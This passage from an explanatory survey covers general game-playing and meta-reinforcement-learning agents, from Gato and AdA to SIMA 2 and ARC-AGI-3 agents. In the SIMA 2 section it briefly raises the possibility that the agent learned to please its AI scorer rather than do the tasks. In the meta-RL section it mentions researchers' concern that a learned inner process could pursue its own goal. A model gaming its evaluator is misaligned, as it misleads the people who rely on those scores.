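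Hafner and colleagues made the game easier. They made blocks break faster, because a policy that picks its actions partly at random would rarely hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row. The agent could also craft a tool with one command instead of moving items around a menu. "All ten runs" means that each trained agent found a diamond at some point, though not necessarily in every episode. Still, every episode took place in a newly generated world, so DreamerV3 had learned a policy that worked across maps. That policy could not play Atari, and Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for many domains as future work.

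### A learning rule discovered by machine

People designed the learning rules in all these systems, but DeepMind's DiscoRL automates that step. As Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain in *disco rl*, an RL agent normally improves by reducing a loss, a formula that researchers write by hand. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network produces the loss. The meta-network starts out random, and a large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment. The system then calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjusts it in the direction that improves performance, and repeats the process. Over time, agents trained with the meta-network perform better.

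One version of the rule, Disco57, came from training on the 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues used it, unchanged, to train new agents on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. They then added those environments to the training set to discover a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules beat or roughly equalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

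Here, training on many games produced a general learning rule rather than a general player. Oh and colleagues call the tests on new benchmarks "zero-shot" because the rule did not change. The agents using it still had to train, so their scores are not zero-shot in the sense used for policies. DiscoRL also differs from most meta-RL, which trains a policy to adapt without changing its weights.

### Turning every task into a sequence

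The second route requires a network that can accept a game screen, a sentence and the joint angles of a robot arm. Reed and colleagues solved this in Gato by turning everything into tokens, the numbered units that language models use for pieces of text:

- A piece of text becomes a number below 32,000.
- A button press becomes a number below 1,024.
- A continuous value, such as the force on a joint, goes into one of 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.
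- An image becomes a row of square patches, 16 pixels on a side, which a small image network converts into the same internal format as the other tokens.

Each time step of a task then consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens. Gato learns to predict the next token, and training counts only its errors on text and actions. When it plays a game, it produces action tokens one at a time, a decoder converts them into button presses, and the next screen is added to the sequence. Since two tasks may look alike, Gato usually first receives part of a successful demonstration to show which task it should do.

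Gato has about 1.2 billion weights. On over 450 of its 604 tasks, it scored more than halfway from random play to the specialist's level. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. In the remaining seven games, even the specialist agents that supplied the recordings scored below the average human.

Reed and colleagues kept only recordings that scored at least 80% as well as the specialist, because an imitator copies bad play as readily as good. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use the bad play too. The network is trained on recordings of DQN agents at every stage of learning 41 Atari games, from beginner to expert. At each step, it receives the screen and learns to predict the return from that point on, then the action, then the immediate reward. Because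 the return comes before the action, the network learns which actions go with high returns and which go with low ones.

In play, the aim is to act like a player who is about to score a lot, but the target also has to be achievable. Lee and colleagues therefore pick each possible return R with a weight of

P(R) × exp[ κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) ]

where P(R) is the network's own probability for that return, κ is 10, and returns run from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100. Suppose the network gives a return of 10 a probability of 0.9 and a return of 40 a probability of 0.1. The weights come to about 11.0 and 14.8, so the better outcome becomes the more likely target. A return of 100 with a probability of one in a million has a weight of only 0.02, so the agent almost never aims for it. Having chosen a target, the network picks an action that fits it.

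This single network averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the DQN recordings. It also beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games, but networks that specialised in one game were still better. Training took so long that Lee and colleagues could evaluate only one run. Choosing good targets for each game has remained a problem. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) criticise the approach for relying on human expertise and propose calculating the targets from the recorded rewards.

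### Did the other games help with a new one?

Reed and colleagues held out four tasks, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared networks with different earlier training ("pretraining") with one that started from random weights.

| Held-out task | Pretraining on everything | Pretraining on similar tasks only | Pretraining on images and text only |
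|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | best | second best | no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | best | close second | worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | close to the maximum | close to the maximum | helped |
| Boxing on Atari | worse than no pretraining | worse than no pretraining | worse than no pretraining |

The pattern makes sense except perhaps for Boxing. Pictures and captions probably help with a 3D world that looks somewhat natural, but help little with a task whose inputs are joint positions. In Boxing, though, even pretraining on other Atari games did not help. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cite work by Rusu and colleagues, who found transfer between Atari games difficult because the visuals, controls and strategies vary so much.

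Transfer worked much better on a real robot arm. In Gato's training data, the arm always stacked a red block on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations. The new task used the same arm and cameras and most of the same movements, and only the colours and shapes were new.

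Lee and colleagues held out five games from pretraining: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They then trained each pretrained network on 1% of the recordings from a held-out game, and all of them beat a network that started from scratch on the same data. Their method did best. Part of its lead over the network that started from scratch may come from the method rather than the pretraining, because that network used a different algorithm, conservative Q-learning. But conservative Q-learning also did better with pretraining than without, so training on the other games seems to have helped.

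None of these tests is zero-shot, since every network trained on the new task before its test. Reed and colleagues hoped that Gato could pick up a new task from a demonstration in its prompt. In early trials these demonstrations made no significant difference, perhaps because Gato can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, which for some tasks covers just a few time steps.

### How one task can harm another

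A network that learns several tasks shares its weights among them. Each task has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights improves performance on that task fastest. Training on the tasks together follows the average of their gradients. When the gradients point in conflicting directions, a change that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another.

The corridor from the first section shows how, if we reduce it to a single choice between right and left. Suppose one weight w controls the choice, and the probability of going right is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ). If the treasure is on the right and worth 1, the expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to w is p(1 − p). If the treasure is on the left, the gradient is −p(1 − p). An untrained agent has p = 0.5, so the two gradients are +0.25 and −0.25. They average to zero, so the agent learns nothing, although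 it could easily learn either task alone.

If the treasure on the left is instead worth 100, the gradient for that task becomes −25, the average is about −12.4, and the agent learns to go left every time. It ends up worse at the right-hand task than when it chose at random. The two tasks already conflicted, but the difference in reward scale determines which one the agent fails.

Putting rewards on a common scale removes the second problem. Lee and colleagues reduce every reward to −1, 0 or +1, which stops a game with large scores from dominating but also hides the difference between small and large prizes within a game. To solve the first problem, the network needs an input that identifies the task. With the coloured sign from the first section, the network can use a weight that means "go right on red and left on blue", and training on either task pushes that weight in the same direction.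 Like the sign, Gato's demonstrations identify the task.

Conflicting rewards can also cause trouble within a single game. An earlier version of Agent57 used one network to estimate returns from both the game score and the novelty bonus, and it was sometimes unstable even in simple environments. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected that the two rewards were too different for one network. They gave each reward its own network, and training became much more stable.

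It is harder to say how much conflicting gradients contribute to the disappointing performance of multi-game networks. Gato's 23 games against 44 for the Atari-only network could reflect interference from the other tasks, but Atari also made up only about a fifth of Gato's training samples, and the network had to fit hundreds of other tasks into the same number of weights. Reed and colleagues expect a larger network to do better. But when Lee and colleagues enlarged their conservative Q-learning networks, performance on the training games did not improve, and the larger networks did much worse on the new games. They blame this on the instability of training a network towards its own estimates, as DQN does.

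### From Atari to a thousand commercial games

Commercial video games offer more variety, but their players' button presses are usually not recorded. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used videos in which players show a picture of their controller in the corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. A network identified the buttons from these pictures correctly in 96% of frames. After dropping stretches with little activity, Magne and colleagues had 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. They covered up the controller in the training videos so that NitroGen couldn't read the button presses from it.

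NitroGen takes one frame and outputs the next 16 controller actions. To test transfer, Magne and colleagues pretrained it on all the games but one, then trained it on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with a network that had the same design, data and computing budget but no pretraining. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game.

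With only 30 hours of play from the 3D game, pretraining improved success by 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation and 5% on mechanics peculiar to that game. These are relative gains, so 52% could mean a rise from 40% of tasks to about 61%. The widely quoted "up to 52%" is the best result from one category in one game, an action role-playing game, which was also the most common type in the training data. Pretraining helped a lot with skills that many games share but hardly at all with mechanics specific to the new game.

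Luo and colleagues describe a larger study with similar results, in which Zhang and colleagues trained game-playing models in 120 configurations that varied the amount of data, number of worlds and model size. Training on a greater variety of worlds improved transfer to related worlds but made little difference in very different ones. Early in training, the models learned to handle the controls, which helped in almost every world. Later learning helped mostly in the training worlds and similar ones.

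*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent built on a model that could already process images and text. The agent acts only by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys, so the same actions work in any computer game. ByteDance trained it on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of play, some of it by people who explained their thinking aloud.

Copying human play frame by frame created another problem for Game-TARS. A player who walks forward holds the same key for many frames, and more than 90% of the recorded actions repeated the one before. A network can get most of these right by repeating the previous action, without learning when to stop. ByteDance therefore halved the weight of each further repetition in training, from 1 for a new action to 1/2, then 1/4 and so on. The finished agent succeeded about twice as often as the previous best on a set of Minecraft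 tasks, and came close to first-time human players in 3D browser games that it had not trained on. The browser-game result is stronger evidence of generality than anything from Atari, but it is hard to know how much of the agent's performance there comes from playing many games and how much from the images and text that the underlying model had already learned from.

### Is this still reinforcement learning?

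Most of these broad agents, including Gato, learned by imitation. NitroGen copied people and used no RL. Game-TARS also learned mainly by imitation, with later reinforcement fine-tuning to teach it to reason only when necessary. Multi-Game Decision Transformers use rewards, but as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, these models essentially learn by supervised prediction from recorded data. The agents that learned by trial and error, such as MuZero, Agent57 and DreamerV3, needed separate training for each game.

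So the term "general RL" is well supported for training methods, but much less so for the players they produce. Lee and colleagues had one network learn all 41 games by playing them. It reached a respectable median of 68% of human performance, close to the 70% they calculated for an earlier multi-game agent, but the network they trained on recordings did better.

An agent that can play an unfamiliar game is general whether it learned by practice or by copying, but imitation has limits that practice does not. Hafner and colleagues note that Gato cannot improve on its own. Recordings of good play also rarely show how to recover from a blunder. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that, after supervised training, an agent for games, robots and computer interfaces was capable but seldom coped well with mistakes. An agent that learns from recordings can outperform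 its teachers, as Lee and colleagues' network did when it exceeded the best recorded scores in a number of games, but it depends on someone else having explored the game first.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learns a world model from recorded Minecraft play and then trains a policy inside that model, without practising in the real game. It has to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard and craft items through the menus, without the shortcuts that DreamerV3 had.

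Other developers train agents by imitation first and then by RL. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, an agent trained on about 2,400 hours of recorded play, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play from the game Honkai: Star Rail, and finally by RL in that game. They tested it on two quests from the same game that it had never trained on. Between the first and last stages of training, its success rate at reaching milestones rose from 34% to 80% on one quest and from 48% to 84% on the other.

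## How can an agent learn a new task without being retrained?

Gato needed further training before it could stack blocks of new colours, whereas the adaptive agent in the corridor found the treasure using only its memory. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the main way to produce adaptive agents, applies RL to a family of tasks so that the policy learns how to learn a new one.

### A machine with two arms

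Suppose an agent plays gambling machines that each have two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent isn't told which is which. The better arm is on the left in half of the machines and on the right in the rest. A policy that always pulls the same arm earns 0.5 per pull on average. Training such a policy further can't raise that average, because neither the left nor the right arm is better on every machine.

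An agent with a memory can stay with an arm after a payout and switch after a miss. Its first pull is still a guess, with an average payout of 0.5. If it guessed the good arm, it gets a payout and stays with probability 0.9, or misses and switches to the bad arm with probability 0.1, so its second pull averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it guessed the bad arm, it misses and switches to the good arm with probability 0.9, so its second pull also averages 0.82.

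This rule stays at 0.82 however long the agent plays, because it uses only the latest result. An agent can do better by remembering all its results and choosing the arm that most of them favor. A payout indicates that the arm just pulled is the good one, a miss indicates that the other arm is, and these indications are right nine times in ten. After three pulls, the agent has a 97% chance of choosing the good arm, so its fourth pull is worth about 0.88. With more pulls, this value approaches the maximum of 0.9.

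### The slow loop and the fast loop

In meta-RL, nobody programs such a rule. The training program repeatedly draws a task from the family and lets the agent attempt it k times. Each attempt is a trial. Training pushes up

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], with the average over tasks and the sum over every step of all k trials,

where θ stands for the network's weights. Between trials the task returns to its starting position, but the agent keeps its memory, which the program clears only when a new task begins. Because the sum runs across trials, one that earns little can still raise the total if the agent discovers something that it uses later.

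Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, put this into practice with a recurrent network, which carries its hidden state from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ)

The new hidden state depends on the old one, the current observation, and the agent's last action and reward. The network also receives a signal when a trial ends. Learning now happens at two speeds. The slow outer loop is an ordinary RL algorithm that adjusts θ over many tasks. The fast inner loop changes h at every step while θ stays fixed. On the two-armed machines, the outer loop would have to discover that following the majority works, and the inner loop would keep the count for each machine. After training, only the inner loop is needed.

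Duan and colleagues tested their agent on machines with up to 50 arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. With 50 arms and only 10 pulls, it earned 6.8 on average, slightly more than the best method designed by people (6.6). With 500 pulls it earned 439, compared with 464 for the Gittins index, a classical method with a strong theoretical basis. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, it matched that method's results, so the network was capable of the better strategy but the outer loop had not found it.

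They also trained an agent to find a target in small 3D mazes and tested it on new ones. Its successful searches took 52 steps on average in the first trial and 39 in the second. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched the maze again.

### What the inner loop can learn

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues developed the same idea in the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They froze the weights after training, so any improvement during a test had to come from the hidden state. One of their tasks was the two-armed machine described above. Agents that didn't receive the reward as an input performed no better than chance, because the inner loop had nothing to learn from.

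Another of their machines shows that the inner loop can learn to give up immediate reward for information. It had eleven arms, and the agent got five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tried the ordinary arms one by one until it found the best one would earn 11 on average.

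Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow ran with monkeys. The agent saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which earned a reward whichever side of the screen it appeared on. After one guess, successful agents chose the right picture every time, even with pictures they had not seen in training. But training was unreliable, and only 43% of runs reached this level with the better of two network designs.

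The learned procedure can differ from the algorithm that produced it. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on one task with an algorithm that does no planning, yet the agent's choices followed a pattern that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning. They caution that the pattern has other explanations. Still, training can produce a process inside the agent that nobody designed, so some safety researchers worry that such a process could have a goal of its own.

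The inner loop also depends on the family of tasks the agent trained on. On the machine whose arms have reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a miss on one arm makes it more likely that the other is the better arm. Agents trained on such linked arms did worse on machines with independent arms, where this inference fails. They did better when the probabilities changed but the arms stayed linked. For example, agents trained on probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 also handled the harder case of 0.6 and 0.4.

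### Retraining, but only briefly

Another branch of meta-RL keeps the learning in the weights and makes it quick. Its founding method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe in their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. MAML looks for starting weights φ from which a few training steps are enough for any task in the family. For each task i it takes a practice step,

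θᵢ′ = φ − α ∇Lᵢ(φ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on that task (in RL, the expected return with a minus sign) and α sets the size of the step. It then adjusts φ to reduce the losses measured after these steps.

In the one-weight corridor from the previous section, training on both tasks together left the agent at w = 0, choosing at random. But w = 0 is the ideal starting point for MAML, because with α = 10, a single step on either task raises the chance of going the correct way from 50% to 92%. From w = 3, where the agent goes right 95% of the time, a step on the left-hand task would raise its chance of going left only from 5% to 7%.

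Neither approach is better on every task. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a simulated running task in which MAML scored about −150 and three memory-based methods, including RL², scored about −25. On some simulated robot-arm tasks, though, MAML succeeded almost every time, while the success rate of VariBAD, a memory-based method, fluctuated between 50% and 80%. MAML also assumes that one set of starting weights is close to good weights for every task, which becomes less plausible as the tasks become more varied.

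### XLand: tasks by the million

DeepMind built XLand, a much wider family of tasks than gambling machines or small mazes. It is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and the goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) define a task as a world, a goal for each player and the policies of any other players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". The agent sees a first-person picture and a coded version of its goal, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step at which the goal is met. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

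An agent learns little from most random tasks because they are too easy or too hard. Before training on a task, the system tried it ten times with the agent and ten times with a random policy. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high, the agent usually beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. As the agent improved, harder tasks passed this filter. The system also adjusted the filter's thresholds during training by copying and varying the settings of the agents that did best.

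At the start, even the filter wasn't enough, because the agent could not observe its reward and risked losing reward it was already earning whenever it moved an object. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. In the first two, they rewarded an agent for meeting its goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again, which taught the agents to interact with the world. By the end of the second generation, the agents earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, though often not much. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward, and each began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

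The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the held-out tasks, including every one that people could solve. Its median score was 112% of an estimate of the best possible score, but that estimate came from other trained agents, so the figure does not mean that the agent outplayed people. DeepMind reports that each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

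These were zero-shot results. In unfamiliar situations, the agent often moved things around until it reached a rewarding state, then stopped. There was little to discover through this apparent experimenting, because the agent was given its goal and objects behaved the same way in every task.

### AdA: rules that the agent has to discover

DeepMind trained AdA in a world called XLand 2.0. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes this world's "production rules", each of which has a condition and a result. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A task can hide a whole rule from the agent, or just an object in it or the relation that triggers it.

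In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects the agent needs. The agent can only find out which pair is which by trying, and a mistake may make it impossible to succeed in that trial. The next trial restores the objects, and the agent still remembers what happened.

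A program generated a pool of 25 billion training tasks by chaining one to four rules that lead to the goal, then adding irrelevant objects and rules that lead to dead ends. AdA had one to six trials per task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its inputs included the number of trials left and its reward, which the earlier XLand agent did not observe.

Three other parts of the design mattered a great deal:

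- **Curriculum.** The system kept an archive of 1,000 tasks that seemed to have the most left to teach, and AdA trained only on those. To rank tasks, it measured how far AdA's predictions of its own return were from what then happened, using the same kind of error as the bracket in the Q-learning rule. Only the last trial counted. Large errors are normal while an agent explores, but in the last trial they suggest that it still hasn't mastered the task.
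- **Memory.** AdA used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can look back directly at stored information from earlier steps. Its memory reached back about 1,800 steps, or four minutes. A plain recurrent network of the same overall size failed to adapt in this world, although adding a similar look-back mechanism recovered most of the transformer's performance.
- **Distillation.** For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller agent that had already been trained. Without this help, a transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million. With it, the larger network was clearly better.

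On 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, AdA scored higher on over 80% when given more trials. The biggest gain came between one trial and two. On the first trial, it matched an agent trained only on single trials, so practice at adapting had not made its first attempts worse. In Wrong Pair Disappears, it tried different combinations in the early trials, then took shorter routes to the objects once it had found the right pair. When given eight trials, it scored nearly as well on the last one as a version of AdA that had received extra training on the test tasks.

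AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although it had never trained with them. In one experiment, a better-trained agent controlled AdA's body for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA then scored higher in the remaining trials than it did without the demonstration, but not as high as the demonstrator.

### As fast as a person?

DeepMind compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-designed, held-out tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks. People can't clear their memories between tests, so each player got only one series of trials on a given task, with one, two, three, five or eight trials in the series. Both AdA and the players improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' scores.

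The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so their rate of improvement is better evidence than the scores. It suggests that, within XLand, AdA needs about as few attempts as a person to work out a new task. That doesn't mean AdA is as efficient a learner overall, because the players had 23 practice tasks, whereas AdA had 100 billion training steps, or more than a century of play. However, the players also had a lifetime's experience of handling objects, while AdA began with none.

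People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which one object must be used to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. But AdA solved some tasks that people failed, probably because those tasks required complicated control of the body.

### What scaling improved

AdA performed better with a larger network, a longer memory and more training tasks. Among transformers with 6 million to 265 million weights, larger ones scored higher on first attempts, but size helped most when the agent had several trials, and on the tasks where AdA was weakest. Longer memories had a similar effect. Five trials took at most 1,500 steps, yet performance over them kept improving as the memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, so a longer memory helped even when the shorter one already covered the whole task.

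Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also raised scores on held-out tasks, and the larger of two networks benefited more. Large networks seem prone to overfit even a pool of 200 million tasks, much as the Procgen agents memorised small sets of levels. A larger network helped less when simple terrain made the tasks easier.

Training also determined how long AdA could keep learning. When trained with at most six trials per task, it stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the team raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, AdA kept adapting for over 30 minutes. Lengthening the memory alone did not help, because the agent had never learned to use it.

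These trends are less certain than the main result. The team ran each comparison only once, though it saw little variation between runs elsewhere. The networks were still improving when training stopped, and the largest one did not always perform best for a given amount of computing.

### Cost and the edge of the family

The main single-player version of AdA took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, including a week for the smaller teacher. Meta-RL uses a great deal of compute in the outer loop so that the agent can later learn each new task with very little. This is worthwhile if the agent will meet many new tasks from the same family, but for a single task, training a specialist usually makes more sense.

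A more basic limit is that AdA adapts only within the family of tasks it was trained on. Even in held-out tasks, it has the same body and controls and receives its goal in the same code. If the observations took a different form, engineers would have to replace the part of the network that processes them. Human demonstrations helped AdA on some tasks but could not make up for what its training tasks lacked. AdA's failure at Spacer Tool is the same problem that Wang and colleagues found with independent arms. The inner loop learns quickly because the outer loop has built in assumptions about what tasks are like, and those assumptions can be wrong.

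An agent also needs feedback to adapt. At every step, AdA observes its reward, which XLand can always calculate. Outside a simulation, an agent may have to work out for itself whether it is succeeding.

### After AdA

Hoppmann and Scholz still call AdA the state of the art in meta-RL, three years after it appeared. Much of the later work they describe aims to make such agents more flexible or less resource-intensive. AMAGO, for instance, converts any kind of observation into a fixed-size summary, so only this first stage has to change between environments. Other designs add a layer that compares whole trials, which reduces how much experience and how large a network they need. Small devices can't run a large transformer, and many applications in medicine and engineering still use MAML.

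It is still hard to tell which methods are best because researchers test them on different tasks and often leave terms such as "adaptation speed" undefined. Hoppmann and Scholz propose standard definitions, but they concede that rewards from different RL tasks may not be comparable even after rescaling.

They also observe that the ability to adapt no longer needs a special design and increasingly emerges from training large transformers on varied data, as it does in language models that pick up a task from their prompts. If so, progress depends more on the supply of tasks. AdA's designers wrote XLand's generator by hand, and AdA had no chance to learn whatever they left out. Hoppmann and Scholz expect future systems to generate their own environments as well, but they describe research on this as very sparse compared with work on learning algorithms.

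## How did language models come to play unfamiliar games?

A language model starts with far more varied training data than XLand's generator could produce for AdA, because people have written about almost everything they do. Developers usually pretrain a large network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and often images, then use RL to train it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

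Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge. Knowing that keys open doors and that unsupported objects fall, for example, helps it predict the next words of a game guide or a physics textbook. Pretraining therefore gives the model the experience of objects that AdA lacked, though only secondhand.

The RL stage trains the model to use this knowledge over many steps. The reward might be 1 if the model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer, so training strengthens whatever tends to work, such as writing out intermediate steps or trying a second approach when the first fails. Developers also let the model use tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model receives the output as more text. An attempt then becomes a long series of actions and observations,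 much like a game.

### One training step with four attempts

A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Where DreamerV3 compares each result with its critic's estimate, GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each result with the group's average. The advantage of attempt i, which had reward rᵢ, is

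Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model can either work through a problem in steps or answer at once. A single weight w sets the probability that it works in steps, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), so at w = 0 the two are equally likely. The model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

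| Attempt | Approach | Reward | Advantage | Push on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in steps | 1 | +1.73 | +0.87 |
| 2 | in steps | 0 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| 3 | at once | 0 | −0.58 | +0.29 |
| 4 | at once | 0 | −0.58 | +0.29 |

Each push is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen approach. That gradient is 1 − p = 0.5 for working in steps and −p = −0.5 for answering at once. The four pushes average 0.29, so with a learning rate of 1, w rises from 0 to 0.29, and the probability of working in steps rises from 50% to 57%.

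Attempt 2 may have failed only because of an arithmetic error, yet it counts against a good approach. Such errors tend to average out over many problems. In a real model, an attempt's advantage applies to every token in it, useful or not. GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the policy.

If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore need to be moderately difficult for the current model, as were the tasks that XLand's filter selected. Pretraining matters because it makes some early successes likely. A network with random weights would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

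### SIMA 2: a language model with a keyboard and mouse

Knowledge and reasoning alone don't enable a model to play a fast video game. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) gave two ordinary Gemini models tasks in ten 3D environments. Even after considerable work on the prompts, the small Flash-Lite model succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger Pro model in 7.0%.

SIMA 2 is a Flash-Lite model trained further on gameplay. It receives an instruction and recent frames of video, with no access to the game's internal data. It writes text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. As it is still a language model, it can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. It can follow instructions in French or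 Mandarin, although its gameplay data were all in English.

Most of those data came from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. Some worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so each instruction came before the action. A player who describes a recording afterwards may misstate what they were trying to do. Recordings of play contain no written reasoning, so the team used Gemini Pro to add some to a small set of examples. They also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to limit how much the model forgot.

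SIMA 2 then trained with RL on tasks that each consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that checked for success, for example by reading a message on the screen. In the ten training environments, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, the team's 2024 agent, and came close to experienced human players. It was weaker at combat, where a player may have only a fraction of a second to react.

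The team kept two games out of this training. One was ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village that first went on sale in 2024. The other was Minecraft, where the team tested the agents on 50 types of task from a benchmark called MineDojo. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In Minecraft it completed tasks of 26 types, compared with two for SIMA 1.

People who had never played ASKA or Minecraft succeeded at about 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% of the Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team considers SIMA 2's first attempts to be approaching this level, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts, and the comparison covers zero-shot play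 rather than speed of learning. ASKA is the better test of play in an unfamiliar game because there is so much writing about Minecraft on the internet, although ASKA shares gathering, crafting and building with the training games.

The extra training made the model worse at some other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on a science test. The team calls these losses minor. The drop in science seems larger than that, but the model did keep most of its abilities while learning a very different one.

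### Practice without human players

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations, using two more Gemini models:

1. The first looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task that seems achievable.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. The second watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had adjusted its instructions so that its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings.
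4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can see which skills score badly and propose more practice on them.

The team first tested the scoring and training alone, on a fixed list of ASKA tasks such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of practice in ASKA. A Gemini-based scorer supplied both the training signal and the final marks, so part of the improvement may come from SIMA 2 learning to produce videos that the scorer rates highly, rather than from doing the tasks better.

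A second test is more convincing. After SIMA 2 had practised on tasks from the task setter, people gave it instructions to guide it through the early stages of ASKA. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. The team also had it practise in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates realistic 3D worlds, and its scores then rose on most navigation tasks in natural landscapes. So what it learned from practising transferred, at least for navigation.

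This process retrains SIMA 2 by changing its weights, but it needs no human players. SIMA 2 can remember only a short stretch of recent history because it has to respond quickly.

### Learning a game by taking notes

In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games from the first section, each game gives the agent a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, without stating the rules or the goal. The model's weights stay fixed, as AdA's did, so the agent learns only through changes to the model's context (the text and images it can take in at once) and any files it keeps.

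*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent of this kind, built on the openly available model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent forms a hypothesis about a game's rules and plays a short batch of actions to test it. It records the outcome in files, which hold confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. A long game produces more text than fits in the model's context, but the agent can still read the files after the earlier text is gone. The list of rejected hypotheses also helps the agent avoid wasting actions on ideas it has already ruled out.

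In a game called LS20, for example, the player has to reach a goal that opens only if a key in the corner of the screen matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles change the key. After a few moves, an agent's notes might list "stepping on the white plus turns the key" as confirmed and "the plus disappears when touched" as ruled out, alongside a script that finds the shortest route round the walls. The agent can start the next level from these notes.

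Frieder trained no weights on the test games. One of the selected submissions switches to different weights after six hours, but those weights came from earlier RL on recordings of the agent at work. The paper's title refers to its finding that the result depended on many design and training choices rather than any single component.

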